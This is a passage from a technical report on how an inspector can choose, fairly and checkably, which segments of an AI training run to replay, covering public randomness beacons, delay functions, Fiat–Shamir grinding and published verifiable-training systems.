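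A miner can steer the draw only because it knows the result before it decides whether to publish. A verifiable delay function takes this knowledge away. It is a calculation with a fixed number of steps that have to run one after another, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. It also yields a short proof, with which others can check the result quickly. The usual calculation starts with a number x and squares it T times:

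x → x² → x⁴ → … → x^(2^T)

This takes place in a mathematical group whose size nobody knows, because someone who knew the size could skip most of the steps.

Suppose the seed comes from running a block hash through a delay function that takes an hour. A miner that has just found a block would need an hour to learn which segments the block selects. By then, other miners will have found several more blocks, and the miner's own block will be worthless if withheld. A delay function also simplifies joint coin tossing. Both sides can send their numbers before a deadline without hashing them first, because whoever sends last has no time to calculate the result.

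The delay has to be long enough even on the fastest machine an attacker might own. If that machine is ten times faster than the public ones, it finishes an hour's calculation in six minutes, so the period for contributions has to be shorter than six minutes. Once that period ends, seeing the result early does no harm in a replay scheme, because the root is already committed.

The blockchain Chia has used a verifiable delay function since 2021. The drawbacks Bonneau lists are the wait, the need for someone to do the calculation, and mathematical assumptions that are newer than those behind ordinary signatures. Bonneau and three co-authors also proved in 2025 that joint protocols need some form of delay to withstand a dishonest majority. drand avoids the delay by assuming that fewer than 11 of its 20 nodes are dishonest.

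| Source | Who could foresee or steer the draw | What outsiders can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's private number | The inspector | Nothing |
| Joint coin toss | Trainer and inspector together | That both numbers match their hashes |
| Public dice | Anyone who controls the roll | The recording and the witnesses' accounts |
| NIST beacon | NIST or an intruder | The signature, and that the value is unchanged |
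| drand | 11 of 20 nodes can foresee it, none can steer it | That it is the only valid value for the round |
| Block hash | Miners can steer it, at a price | That the block is in the chain |
| Block hash with delay function | Nobody, if the delay is long enough | The block and the proof of the calculation |

Drand is usually the best choice for a regulator that wants the public to be able to check its draws. It is free, and a bribed inspector cannot influence it.

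### From a root to ten segment numbers

Suppose audit number 17 concerns the run of 200 segments, numbered 0 to 199, and the inspector wants to replay ten.

1. Before the trainer submits its root, the inspector announces the audit number, the number of replays, the beacon and its public key, the round and the deadline. In this case, the root is due at 12:00 on 1 March, and the round is the quicknet round scheduled for 13:00. It also publishes the program for the remaining steps.
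2. The trainer delivers its root by 12:00. The inspector confirms it, and both keep the signed receipt.
3. At 13:00, both sides fetch the value of the round and check its signature.
4. They compute the seed:

   seed = H(beacon value ‖ root ‖ audit number)

   Each of the three entries has a fixed length, so that nobody can read the same bytes in two ways.
5. They expand the seed into as many random bytes as they need:

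   x_1 = H(seed ‖ 1), x_2 = H(seed ‖ 2), and so on
6. They read x_1 one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255. They discard any that is 200 or more, skip repetitions, and stop when they have ten segments.

Suppose x_1 begins with the bytes 143, 27, 231, 88, 143, 5, 199, 212, 61, 174, 120, 36 and 92. The inspector discards 231 and 212 because no segments have those numbers, and skips the second 143. The draw consists of segments 5, 27, 36, 61, 88, 92, 120, 143, 174 and 199.

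The beacon value makes the seed unpredictable. The root ties the draw to this one record, so two trainers audited in the same round get different segments. The audit number gives separate draws to two agencies that inspect the same record.

Step 6 discards numbers that are too large because dividing each byte by 200 and taking the remainder would favor some segments. Bytes 5 and 205 would both lead to segment 5, for example, but only 100 would lead to segment 100. Segments 0 to 55 would come up twice as often as the others, so a trainer that put its 20 fabricated segments among numbers 56 to 199 would pass about 43% of the time instead of 34%. *On-Chain Randomness Gotchas* (Ajienka, 2025) describes this modulo bias and two remedies. One is the discarding used in step 6, and the other is to take the remainder of a number at least 128 bits longer than necessary, which makes the bias negligible.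 Taking the remainder of the whole 256-bit hash would therefore also work, with a new hash for each segment.

To make a separate random choice for each segment, the inspector can hash the seed with the segment's number and replay the segment if the result falls in the lowest 5% of possible hashes. For daily choices, the inspector names one round per evening in advance.

The developers of drand are working on a common standard for such calculations. Randamu's *How to derive good random values* recommends adding a label with the application name, version and function to every hash, so that different uses of the same beacon value get independent numbers. Its rules for picking several items from a list are still undecided, so for now an inspectorate has to write its own.

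### Why the round must have a name in advance

Quicknet publishes 28,800 values a day. If a bribed inspector could choose among them after seeing them, it would need only about three values, or nine seconds' worth, to find one that misses all 20 fabricated segments. Even if the trainer had fabricated half the run, about 22 of the day's values would let the run pass. The inspector could still truthfully say that its seed came from a public beacon. An inspector that wanted to see certain segments for other reasons could search in the same way.

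A rule such as "the first round after the root arrives" is better but can still be disputed. If the root arrives within a second of a new round, the two sides may disagree about which round counts, and each will already know which one it prefers. Specifying the round number in advance avoids this dispute, and drand (2023) mentions committing to a specific future round as one use of round numbers.

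The rules also have to cover outages. In quicknet, a round's value depends only on its number and the group's key, so if the network fails at 13:00, the inspector can wait until the members sign that round and get the same value. If NIST fails to produce a value, that value never exists, so the rules have to name a substitute. Whoever can interrupt the service might then get a second draw.

### One root, one draw

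If a trainer can withdraw its root after an unlucky draw and submit another, it can improve its odds of passing without influencing the beacon. Each attempt has a 34% chance of passing, so the trainer passes 56% of the time with two attempts, 71% with three, and 98% with ten. Ajienka describes the same trick in blockchain games, where a player's program makes a bet and cancels the transaction if the bet loses.

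The trainer would give a reason. It might say it had hashed the wrong folder, used an outdated format or found a corrupted file, all of which happen to honest trainers too. It could also submit ten roots under different names before the deadline, then decide after the draw which one belonged to the declared run.

An inspectorate can prevent this by accepting one root per run. The trainer may replace the root freely until the deadline, because it knows nothing about the draw yet. It can use this time to open a few segments itself and check that the hashes match. A withdrawal after the deadline counts as a failed inspection. A trainer that discovers a mistake later may add a corrected root and undergo a second draw, but the ten segments from the first draw must still open under the old root and pass.

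The inspector should not be able to redraw segments at will either. Honest runs occasionally fail a replay, so an inspector who keeps drawing until something fails can eventually reject any run. If each inspection has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, ten inspections will produce at least one false alarm in about 5% of honest runs.

### Two states without a common service

If two rival states inspect each other's training runs, one might suspect that NIST would help its own government, and the other might fear that its rival could compromise 11 drand nodes. They can use the three-message coin toss described above, with the inspected state as the trainer. Each side then has to trust only its own random number. The inspecting state knows that its rival could not predict the draw, and the inspected state knows that the inspectors did not pick the segments with its most sensitive data.

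If they also distrust each other's computers, each can bring its own ten-sided die. Both roll under a cup, lift the cups together, add the two digits and keep the last digit of the sum, so 7 and 6 give 3. They do this twenty times to get the seed. If one die is fair and the rolls are independent, every result is equally likely, even if the other die is loaded.

The inspected state's refusal to reveal its number is still a problem. A refusal counts as a failure under the rules, but a government that claims to have lost its number looks less guilty than one whose fabricated segment has failed a replay. The treaty could require the inspected state to leave sealed copies of its number with two neutral countries before the inspectors send their own number.

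Other countries might want assurance that the two rivals have not made a private deal. They can ask for the seed to also include a drand value from a round that comes after the inspected state has committed to its number and the inspectors have sent theirs. The rivals would lose only the ability to arrange the result between themselves, because the draw stays unpredictable as long as either of their own numbers is.

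Some inspectors may prefer to keep the draw secret even after the trainer has committed. If a trainer sees each evening which segments the inspector has selected, it learns how the inspector works, and it can infer from any replay outside the public draw that someone is suspicious. With a secret draw, the inspector can mix in segments that an informant has pointed out. But the inspector must then delay its requests, or ask for more segments than it intends to replay, because the requests would otherwise reveal the selection.

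An inspector can have this secrecy and still prove later that it drew fairly. Before training starts, it generates a secret key and publishes the key's hash. After each root has arrived and the named round has appeared, it computes

seed = H(key ‖ beacon value ‖ root ‖ audit number)

The trainer cannot calculate the seed without the key. The inspector cannot control the seed because it fixed the key before it knew the beacon value. After the inspection, the inspector reveals the key, and anyone can check which segments came from the draw and which the inspector added. To predict the draw in advance, the trainer would need both the inspector's key and the future beacon values. A leak like the one at the American audit board would give it only the key. If the inspector later refuses to reveal the key, outsiders should treat the segments as hand-picked.

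## Can the choice be computed from the trainer's own commitment?

A trainer can also compute the draw itself, without an inspector's number or a beacon, by hashing its root, reading segment numbers off the result and opening those segments. This is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which is used in many cryptographic proofs and signatures. A replay check usually draws too few segments for this to be secure, because a trainer that dislikes the draw can change its record slightly and hash again.

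### From smart cards to Merkle trees

The method goes back to *How To Prove Yourself* (Fiat and Shamir, 1986), which describes a smart card that proves its identity to a reader. The card sends some numbers, the reader replies with random bits, and the card must give an answer that fits both. A forged card passes only if the forger guessed the bits in advance. With 20 bits, this happens about once in a million attempts. If the reader keeps every card that fails and a card costs one dollar, each success costs a forger about a million dollars.

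The card reader contributes only bits that the card could not foresee, so Fiat and Shamir replaced it with a public function that works like a hash. To sign a message, the card applies the function to the message and its own first numbers, uses the output in place of the card reader's random bits, and answers them. Anyone can check the signature later without contacting the card.

This change also helps forgers. They can compute the bits at home and know before sending anything whether a forgery will pass, so they can make a million attempts with a little computing time and without losing any cards. For signatures, Fiat and Shamir therefore raised the number of bits from 20 to at least 72, so that a forger would need about 5 × 10^21 attempts.

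*Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) combines the idea with Merkle trees to prove that a long computation gave a certain result. Whoever makes the claim writes down every step of the computation, encodes the steps in a longer text and commits to that text with a Merkle root. The hash of the claim and the root then determines which places in the text to open. The encoding spreads any error so widely that one round of openings exposes a false claim at least half the time. After k rounds, a false claim passes with probability at most 2^−k, so a cheater has to try about 2^k roots before one passes.

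Eighty such rounds take little effort, because each one opens only a few places in the text. In replay checks, by contrast, nobody has encoded the training log this way, so a single fabricated segment is still only one of the 200 an inspector could choose, and opening a segment means running 500 updates. Micali's encoding is not practical for large training runs. Chiesa and Yogev, in *Tight Security Bounds for Micali's SNARGs*, note that even Micali's own construction is not in use, because nobody knows an efficient enough encoding.

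### Reading segment numbers off the root

For the run with 200 segments, the trainer would compute

seed = H(root ‖ audit number)

and turn the seed into ten segment numbers by the same steps as with a beacon. It could then publish the root and the ten openings as one package.

If the choice is computed from the trainer's own commitment, nobody has to be available to issue a challenge, and a bribed inspector cannot influence which segments are chosen. The package can also still be checked if the beacon's operators shut down the beacon. A university that releases a model could attach such a package, and any reader with enough computing power to replay ten segments could check it.

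Security proofs for this method treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary device that returns fresh random bits for each new input and the same bits when an input is repeated. The only way to learn an output is to query the device. The random oracle is an idealization, because a real hash function such as SHA-256 is a short public program. For a replay check, the assumption means that a trainer can find a root with a convenient draw only by trying one root after another. Bitcoin mining depends on much the same assumption, and anyone who found a faster method than trial and error could earn a lot of money with it.

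### The arithmetic of grinding

Cryptographers call this repeated trying grinding. If a false record passes one draw with probability p, the trainer needs 1/p tries on average. Its chance of success within m tries is

1 − (1 − p)^m

which is never more than m · p.

If the trainer fabricated a tenth of the segments in a long run, the probability p that 29 random draws miss all of them is 0.9 to the 29th power, or 4.7%. An inspector who takes the draw from a beacon therefore catches the trainer 95% of the time. If the draw is computed from the trainer's own commitment, the trainer can keep changing the commitment until the draw misses every fabricated segment. This takes about 21 tries on average, and 63 tries give it a 95% chance of passing.

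Penalties don't deter a trainer that grinds either, because it submits only a record that it has already seen pass. If a beacon made the draw, the trainer would have to submit its record without knowing whether the draw would expose it, so a fine could still deter it.

The trainer can also cheat on a much larger scale. In the run of 200 segments with ten draws, it could compute only 18 segments and invent the other 182. All ten draws would land on computed segments about once in half a trillion tries, and a thousand processor cores can make that many tries in less than an hour.

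The inspector therefore needs p to be so small that nobody can make 1/p tries. A common minimum is 2^−80. If s is the fabricated share, the number of draws has to exceed

80 · ln 2 / (−ln(1 − s))

| Share fabricated | 95% detection with a beacon | p below 2^−80 | p below 2^−128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5,518 | 8,828 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,082 | 1,730 |
| 10% | 29 | 527 | 843 |
| 30% | 9 | 156 | 249 |

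*Number of segments the inspector has to draw.*

The inspector cannot draw 527 segments from a run of 200. Because it never draws a segment twice, it needs fewer draws, but it would still have to replay 178 of the 200 to push p below 2^−80. To reduce the share of the run that is replayed, the trainer would have to save checkpoints far more often. With 10,000 segments of ten updates each, 527 draws are only about 5% of the run, but the checkpoints of the model with 10 billion weights take up 1.2 PB.

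Even 2^−80 is modest by cryptographers' standards. Chiesa and Yogev calculate proof sizes for several levels of security, and at the lowest, an attacker who makes 2^96 tries has at most a 2^−96 chance of success. By their rule, an inspector would need 1,270 draws to reach that level against a trainer that fabricated a tenth of the run.

### Why another try costs so little

The trainer can get a new root without repeating any training. It changes one leaf and recomputes the hashes above it, of which there are eight in a tree for 200 segments. Salts are the easiest thing to change because they don't affect training. The trainer can replace the salt of a small leaf, such as the one for the settings, as often as it likes. A processor core computes several million short hashes a second, so 21 tries take well under a millisecond.

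Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how long grinding takes in a working system that checks the answers of language models. A provider commits to the intermediate results of the whole calculation and then proves a sample of its parts. When the sample depended only on the provider's commitment, one grinding attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2, so 21 attempts would take about a quarter of a second.

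Under the beacon protocol, the inspector accepts one root per run and counts a withdrawal as a failure. This does not prevent grinding, because the trainer makes its failed attempts on its own computer, where nobody else sees them.

### More draws, fewer free fields, a slow function or a beacon

Drawing more segments needs no outside help, but the table shows how expensive it is. Three other remedies reduce the number of draws.

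One remedy is to reduce what the trainer can vary. The protocol can derive all salts from a key that the trainer committed to before training, and ban timestamps and comments from the record. This doesn't eliminate the problem, because the trainer can still alter the last digit of a weight in an invented checkpoint. It can also do this in an honest one, since the inspector allows for small deviations. Each try then requires rehashing a block of weights, perhaps 1 MB instead of a few dozen bytes. Even if each try took a thousand times more computation, the inspector could drop only 66 of the 527 draws.

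The inspector could save more draws by making the trainer run the root through a delay function that takes an hour before it learns which segments are drawn. An honest trainer waits only once, but a dishonest one can test many roots in parallel because the tries are independent. With 10,000 machines, it can make 240,000 tries in a day. The inspector then needs 147 draws to keep the dishonest trainer's chance of success below 5%.

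Mixing in a beacon value that appears after the trainer has committed brings the number back to 29, but someone then has to record when the root arrived. Lim and Yong recommend this order for their own system. A service registers exactly one commitment for each request, and an outside value then determines the sample. They warn that grinding becomes possible again if a provider can register several commitments and pick one later, or choose which past beacon value to use. Their software accepts an outside value, but the operator has to provide the registration service.

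A regulator can easily receive a 32-byte root and record the time, so it has little reason to let the trainer compute the draw alone. The pure Fiat–Shamir version makes sense mainly when nobody is available to receive the root, and then only if the training run is divided into many short segments.

### Separate draws during the run

If the trainer computes its own draw, a single hash at the end of the run should select all the segments to replay. Suppose the trainer fabricated 1,000 of 10,000 segments and the rule selects each segment with a probability of 5.4%. With a single hash, the chance that every fabricated segment escapes replay is below 2^−80. If the trainer instead commits after every segment and a new hash decides whether to replay that segment, the trainer can grind one segment at a time. Each fabricated segment escapes 94.6% of the time, so the trainer needs only about 1,057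 tries in total.

*Training Witnesses* decides separately after each update whether to replay it. It hashes the record of that update and everything before it, turns the hash into a number between 0 and 1, and replays the update if the number is at most 0.01. To prevent grinding, the hash includes a secret that the sealed program on the trainer's computer replaces after every use. The trainer therefore cannot calculate whether a different record would have led to a replay.

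The designers also argue that a cheater would need 100 complete training runs on average to get past the checks, because 1/0.01 is 100, but the number depends on how many updates are falsified. A run with one falsified update passes 99% of the time at the first attempt. With 100 falsified updates, a cheater needs about three attempts, and with 1,000 it needs about 23,000. Security against large falsifications therefore depends on keeping the secret from the trainer, which could otherwise retry each falsified update until it wasn't selected for checking, with very little extra computation.

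### Everything declared has to enter the hash

The trainer must not be able to choose any part of its declaration after it knows the draw. If it keeps separate trees for checkpoints and data and computes the seed from the checkpoint root alone, it can see which ten segments the draw selects before it commits to its data. It can then search for batches that produce roughly the declared weight changes in those ten segments, and commit to those batches. The number of draws must also be fixed, because otherwise the trainer could stop drawing just before the first fabricated segment comes up.

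Cryptographers call a Fiat–Shamir transform strong if it hashes the complete public claim and all earlier messages, and weak if it leaves any of these out. *VRMaaS* (2026), a system for proving that a provider scored a model's answers correctly, uses the strong version. Before computing any challenge, it hashes the request number, the commitment to the weights, the verifier's identity and the configuration, along with every earlier message in a fixed order. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which checks samples of a language model's calculations, hashes the full visible response before drawing the sample, so that a provider cannot choose its words after seeing which calculations will be checked.

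For a replay check, the complete version would be

seed = H(label ‖ run number ‖ rules ‖ settings ‖ data root ‖ checkpoint root ‖ final model)

where the rules include the number of draws and the tolerance, and the settings include the code version. The label separates this use of the hash function from its use inside the Merkle tree. Micali's construction has two independent random functions for the same purpose.

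Every additional entry is also something the trainer might vary while grinding, so the inspector should issue the run number and the rules itself.

### The 2025 result on Fiat–Shamir proofs

Cryptographers had known for years that a proof system can be secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but the known examples were artificial. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed the same weakness in a class of proof systems already in practical use, as Fenzi (2026) recounts in *How to prove more false statements*.

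The failed assumption was that a good hash function can stand in for a random oracle. Unlike a random oracle, a hash function can be written as a program. In the affected systems, the person proving the result of a computation may also choose the computation. A cheater can choose one that contains the hash function and arrange for a false result to fit the challenges that the function will produce. Switching to another hash function doesn't help, because the cheater can build that one into the computation instead.

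Fenzi extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora. Fenzi's remedy is to compute the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program. The proof is then provably as secure as the underlying protocol is for ordinary statements.

The security expert Bruce Schneier found the original result exciting in theory but did not expect it to break any real system, according to *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025). Fenzi's extension a year later shows that the problem extends beyond the first class of systems.

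The 2025 result has little effect on the choice of segments for replay. In the affected systems, the verifier checks equations that depend on the challenge, so a cheater can prepare a false claim that fits one particular challenge. An inspector who replays a segment repeats the actual updates, so a fabricated segment fails whatever the challenge was. The trainer can only try to keep that segment from being selected, and the 2025 result offers no faster way to do that than grinding.

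The trainer also chooses the training code, which creates a similar danger. If the declared code contained a table of starting and ending weights, it could return the declared ending weights for every fabricated segment, and all of them would pass. *Training Witnesses* therefore limits the length of the update program, so that the information in the model has to come from the declared data. Inspectors should also read the code. Where a script selects the batches, the trainer should hash both the script and the batches, as Fenzi proposes.

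### Starting weights and data order from a hash of the data

Grinding takes little compute because the trainer computes the hash after it has finished training. If a hash determines how training begins, each new try that the trainer completes requires a whole training run. Choi and colleagues use a hash this way. Their seed, introduced earlier, combines the hashes of all the training examples with a number r that the trainer chooses, and it determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The trainer must also set aside the last examples in this order for testing, so it can't pick convenient test examples.

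The scheme is meant to prevent two forgeries described earlier: "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, and examples designed or reordered to steer the updates. An inspector who has the data hashes can compute the seed, generate the starting weights and compare them with the first checkpoint.

A trainer might instead try seeds until one leads to the model it wants to explain. This would succeed at once with linear models, which end up near the same weights from any start. Choi and colleagues argue informally that large neural networks are different. The units in a hidden layer can swap places without changing the model's behaviour, and a layer of only 20 units has 2.4 × 10^18 possible arrangements. If units are swapped at the start of training, the same units are swapped at the end. Since every arrangement is equally likely at the start, a random seed will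 almost never lead to one particular arrangement. The argument assumes that the different end points lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues do not prove.

### What a 32-bit number leaves free

The number r has 32 bits, so the trainer can choose among about 4.3 billion seeds for the same data. The trainer needs this freedom for honest experiments, but it can also compute the order of examples that each seed produces without doing any training.

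This is far too few tries to find starting weights close to a given large model, but it gives the trainer some influence over the order of the examples. In a run with 18 segments, the chance that seven particular examples all fall into the last segment is one in 18^7, or about 612 million, so about seven of the 4.3 billion seeds would put them there. Examples from the end of a run have had less time to fade from the model.

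A shorter r would not remove this influence, because the trainer can get a new seed by changing a comma in one document. Instead, the inspector could supply r or take it from a beacon after the trainer has committed to its data, which would give each registered run one seed that nobody chose.

### The GPT-2 experiment

The inspector can recompute the starting weights, but it also has to find out whether the trainer really used the examples in the required order. Choi and colleagues found a test that requires no replay. Just after a model has trained on an example, it predicts that example better than comparable text it has never seen. They measure this as

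M(d, W) = average error on the examples set aside − error on example d

where W stands for the weights at a checkpoint. M should jump at the checkpoint that follows the segment containing d. For a sample from each segment, the inspector counts how many examples jump by more than the median for the whole training data. If the declared order were false, about half of them would.

In the main experiment, they trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They ran 18,000 updates and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, M was highest at the checkpoint immediately after each segment. The published checkpoints of Pythia, another family of language models, showed the same pattern. The pattern was clearer in larger models and seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

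The test is cheap enough to apply to every segment. The inspector calculates errors for four samples, each as large as 1% of the training data, and calculating an error takes about a third of the work of training on the example. This adds up to

4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

of the original computation, not counting any segments that the inspector also replays. Replaying ten of 200 segments costs 5%.

The test detected checkpoints that the experimenters had invented by blending the weights of two real ones, even though the model's error seemed to develop normally across them. A related test detected when a segment had skipped part of its declared data. Neither test detects undeclared extra data, because the inspector cannot measure M for examples it doesn't know about. When the experimenters added 5% program code to one segment, only the size of the weight change and a replay revealed it. *Training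 Witnesses* compared its own checks with this method in 2026 and also found that the method does not reliably detect added data. A regulator looking for forbidden training data cares most about additions, so it still needs random replays.

The test also shows only which segment an example belongs to. The order within a segment stays unchecked unless the inspector replays it.

### Where later designs get their seeds

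Choi and colleagues exclude online training and reinforcement learning because a trainer cannot hash data that do not exist yet. An outside seed avoids this limitation. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) suggests generating the seed by hashing the previous block of a blockchain together with the trainer's identity. A trainer who already has a finished model would have to train it again with the new seed, and nobody else can submit a copied run under their own name.

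Such a seed doesn't depend on the data, so a trainer that knows it could still fit examples to their places in the order. The data root therefore has to come first. A protocol can combine the two approaches with

s = H(data root ‖ beacon value)

if the inspector receives the data root before the beacon value appears. The order then depends on the data, the trainer has no r to choose, and the run cannot have started before the beacon value existed. For data that arrive in portions, the trainer can repeat the step with each portion.

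Other designs, including *OVIG*, publish the seed in advance. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) releases a data root, a hash of the starting weights and a public seed that fixes which examples each step uses. It also has a private mode that keeps the seed secret.

All these designs need the trainer's and the inspector's computers to generate the same numbers from the same seed, but computers don't always do this. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) tested a random-number function of PyTorch, a widely used training library, on five types of chips. The results agreed only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. Starting weights and batch order were unaffected, but the random switching-off of parts of the network during training differed between chips, which would make an honest segment fail its replay. The experimenters fixed this by generating longer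 lists in pieces of at most 40,960 numbers.

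## How do existing systems commit and choose, and what did tests find?

Researchers have tested replay far more thoroughly than the random selection of segments that precedes it. Between 2024 and late 2026, four teams published systems in which the trainer commits to its checkpoints and inspectors then replay randomly selected segments. Three of the teams ran real training, and the tests show how reliably a false segment fails replay. None of the four tested whether a trainer could foresee or influence the selection. Two other teams built systems that don't use random selection. In these, a second party repeats the entire run, and a search then finds the first step at which the two results differ.

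### Fabricated runs against the formula

In SciCheck, a system Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, the trainer posts a Merkle root to a ledger after every pass through the data. The hash of the ledger's next block then determines which ten segments of 50 updates each the inspector replays.

The experiments used three kinds of small network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One picked out particle-physics signals from background noise, another distinguished cats from dogs, and the third compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. A run had about 660, 80 or 200 segments, depending on the network. Nguyen and colleagues implemented neither the ledger nor the block hash. A program drew the ten segments at the start of each run.

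They tried three ways of cheating. In the first, the trainer reversed the sign of some entries of the gradient before every update. In the second, it trained on corrupted data, such as cats labelled as dogs. Both alter every update in the run, so any segment the inspector draws will fail. All 810 runs of these two kinds in the main experiment failed.

The inspector's choice of segments matters only for the third kind of cheating, in which the trainer stops early and invents the rest of the run. In the simulation, the cheating trainer committed its last real checkpoint as both the start and the end of every missing segment, and any such segment fails if the inspector chooses it.

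| Share fabricated | Predicted upper bound | Particle physics | Cats and dogs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 38% | 49% | 31% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of fabricated runs that passed ten replays, with 45 runs behind each measured figure.*

The 49% pass rate is well above the supposed upper bound, but in all except one of the passing runs, the draw missed every fabricated segment. With 83 segments, this should happen in 30% of runs, but it happened in 47%. If the 45 draws were independent, a deviation that large would occur a little over 1% of the time. Across all three networks, 53 of 135 runs (39%) passed, which is compatible with a true rate of 35%.

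The remaining run shows a gap in the formula, which assumes that a fabricated segment always fails. The inspector drew the segment in which the trainer had stopped working. The trainer had computed 35 of the 50 updates, so the committed end was off by only 0.58 of the distance the weights should have travelled. That was within the run's tolerance of 0.65, so the segment passed.

Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error the inspector finds when replaying segments of its own honest run. On the cats-and-dogs network, where the chips did not repeat some calculations exactly, the tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. A protocol therefore needs a cap on the tolerance, low enough that a half-computed segment fails. If errors in honest segments exceed the cap, the trainer and inspector need more repeatable arithmetic.

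Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating without replaying anything. The trainer reports some statistics for every update, and the inspector compares them with those of its own run. One statistic measures how far the entries of the gradient agree in direction. If the trainer reverses the sign of a share s of the entries, their average shrinks to (1 − 2s) of its normal value. The statistic depends on the square of the average, so it falls to

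(1 − 2s)²

of normal. Reversing 30% of the signs leaves only 16%, which is easy to spot. But a trainer that invents part of a run can also invent the statistics. In the tests it copied them from its own honest training and added a little noise. None of the three detectors ranked an invented run as more suspicious than an honest one more than 56% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Only the replay exposed these runs.

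Replaying the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. The inspector's own reference run required most of the computation, bringing the total for a first submission to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of training the model again. An inspector who knows the right tolerance from earlier work could avoid most of that computation.

### A draw from a later block, and a check of every segment

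*OVIG* has a more complete rule for the draw. Once the trainer has posted its two roots, one for the final model and one for the saved states, the seed is

seed = H(label ‖ root of final model ‖ root of states ‖ later random value)

where the random value is a block hash or the output of a beacon that appears only after both roots. A committee replays the selected segments and decides by majority.

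The inspectors compare gradients instead of weights. They compute the gradient at the end state they reached and at the one the trainer committed to, using the same batch for both. Then they sort the differences by size and check them against limits at about two dozen points, from the smallest differences to the largest. They check many points because a single overall distance could hide a large deviation in a few weights. The limits come from honest training on ten types of GPU and are multiplied by three for safety.

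This comparison can include a second random draw, which selects the gradient entries to compare. For about 25 million entries, sorting all the differences took 7.3 seconds per check. Using a random sample of 200,000 entries took 0.035 seconds and gave nearly the same limits. The trainer must not know in advance which entries will be sampled, so the sample's seed also depends on the posted roots.

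The tests covered the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For each model and each of several segment lengths, the experimenters prepared 1,000 segments and altered 200 of them at random. They skipped part of a batch, reused an old gradient, used lower numerical precision than declared or changed the input data. The check rejected every altered segment and passed all the others.

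The experimenters checked every segment, so their 0% success rate for cheating applies only to segments that inspectors draw. The chance of drawing a falsified segment must still be calculated from the formula. One setting the designers recommend divides a million updates into 500 segments and replays 25 of them (5%). A trainer that fabricated a tenth of the segments would then pass about 7% of the time, and one that altered a single segment would pass 95% of the time.

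The trainer loses a deposit if a segment fails, and the deposit must be large enough to deter cheating even when the draw is likely to miss it. The designers calculate a deposit of $493 for the 25 draws. With five draws, the deposit rises to $2,436, while the extra computation falls from 14.3% to 3.1% of the training. These figures are projections from measurements on a single GPU, not results from a run of a million updates. The designers also measured transaction fees on a test blockchain and found that the fees hardly depend on segment length.

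In a harder test, the cheating trainer knew the limits and made the largest change they allowed. None of these attempts changed the model's behaviour as intended, even with segments of 2,000 updates. When the experimenters used the distance between weights instead, all the attempts on Qwen3-4B succeeded at that length. Long segments save storage but require a comparison that stays sensitive over many updates.

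Limits measured on one data set do not always work on another. Limits measured on a set of mathematics problems wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a set of general instructions. If an inspector draws 25 segments and a single failure fails the trainer, an honest trainer would fail about 24% of the time. An inspector should therefore measure the limits on data similar to the trainer's.

### Inspectors who might not look

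*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* describes a blockchain whose miners train models instead of solving useless puzzles. After training, the trainer posts a plain list of hashes, one for the weights at the end of each segment. In the basic version, a trusted inspector picks the segments using its own secret random numbers. In the full version, nobody trusts the inspectors, so five of them broadcast random numbers that together determine which segments they replay. As in any joint coin toss, they would have to exchange hashes of these numbers before broadcasting the numbers themselves.

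Inspectors also have a reason to skip the replay. If the checks deter trainers from cheating, an inspector who reports "passed" without checking is almost always right and saves the computation. The designers prove that no payment scheme can stably keep both trainers and inspectors honest if inspectors report only whether a run passed.

Their remedy is to have the trainer process about a fifth of the segments with one of two alternative random seeds, which change the order of the data, and commit to a list of these segments, called "flags". Inspectors can identify a flag only by replaying the segment, and they earn a reward for each one they report correctly.

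An inspector first replays a segment with the normal seed. If the result does not match, it tries one of the alternatives, and if that fails too, it reports the other one without testing it. This saves a replay, but a fabricated segment then looks like a flag, and the report agrees with the trainer's list half the time. With a share s of the segments fabricated and k drawn, the trainer's chance of passing is about

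(1 − s/2)^k

If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, with ten draws the trainer passes 60% of the time instead of 35%. Inspectors could bring this back to 35% by always testing the third seed. A regulator with salaried staff could also secretly add segments it knows are false to their work and see who reports them.

The experiments used two small image models with files of 52 and 163 MB, or roughly 13 and 41 million weights at four bytes each. Each run had 1,000 segments. With 50 draws, nearly all partly fabricated runs failed inspection. Replaying an honest run took each inspector 171 seconds, compared with 2,782 seconds for the training, so five inspectors together add about 31% to the computing time. The inspectors' weights must match the trainer's exactly, but all the experiments ran on one computer, so they do not show whether weights would match between different chips.

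*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) adopts the flags and the random replays but gives each miner a different model to train. A block hash serves as public randomness to sort the miners into groups, for example 20 trainers and five inspectors. After every segment, the trainer uploads the starting weights, the seed and a hash of the result to a shared storage network. Once the whole run is finished, each inspector picks segments at random, but Cao and colleagues do not specify a source for these random numbers, so outsiders could not check the draw. The trainer also knows its inspectors from the beginning and has the whole run to bribe them. Naming the inspectors early gives them time to download the data, but an inspectorate with its own copy would not need that time.

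The system also selects segments by lottery. After each segment, the trainer hashes its new weights together with the previous block. If the hash falls below a threshold, the trainer may add a block to the chain and earn a reward, and every other miner replays that segment. The trainer wants to be selected here, so it has a reason to grind. But each new attempt requires retraining the segment with a different seed, so grinding takes as much work as honest mining.

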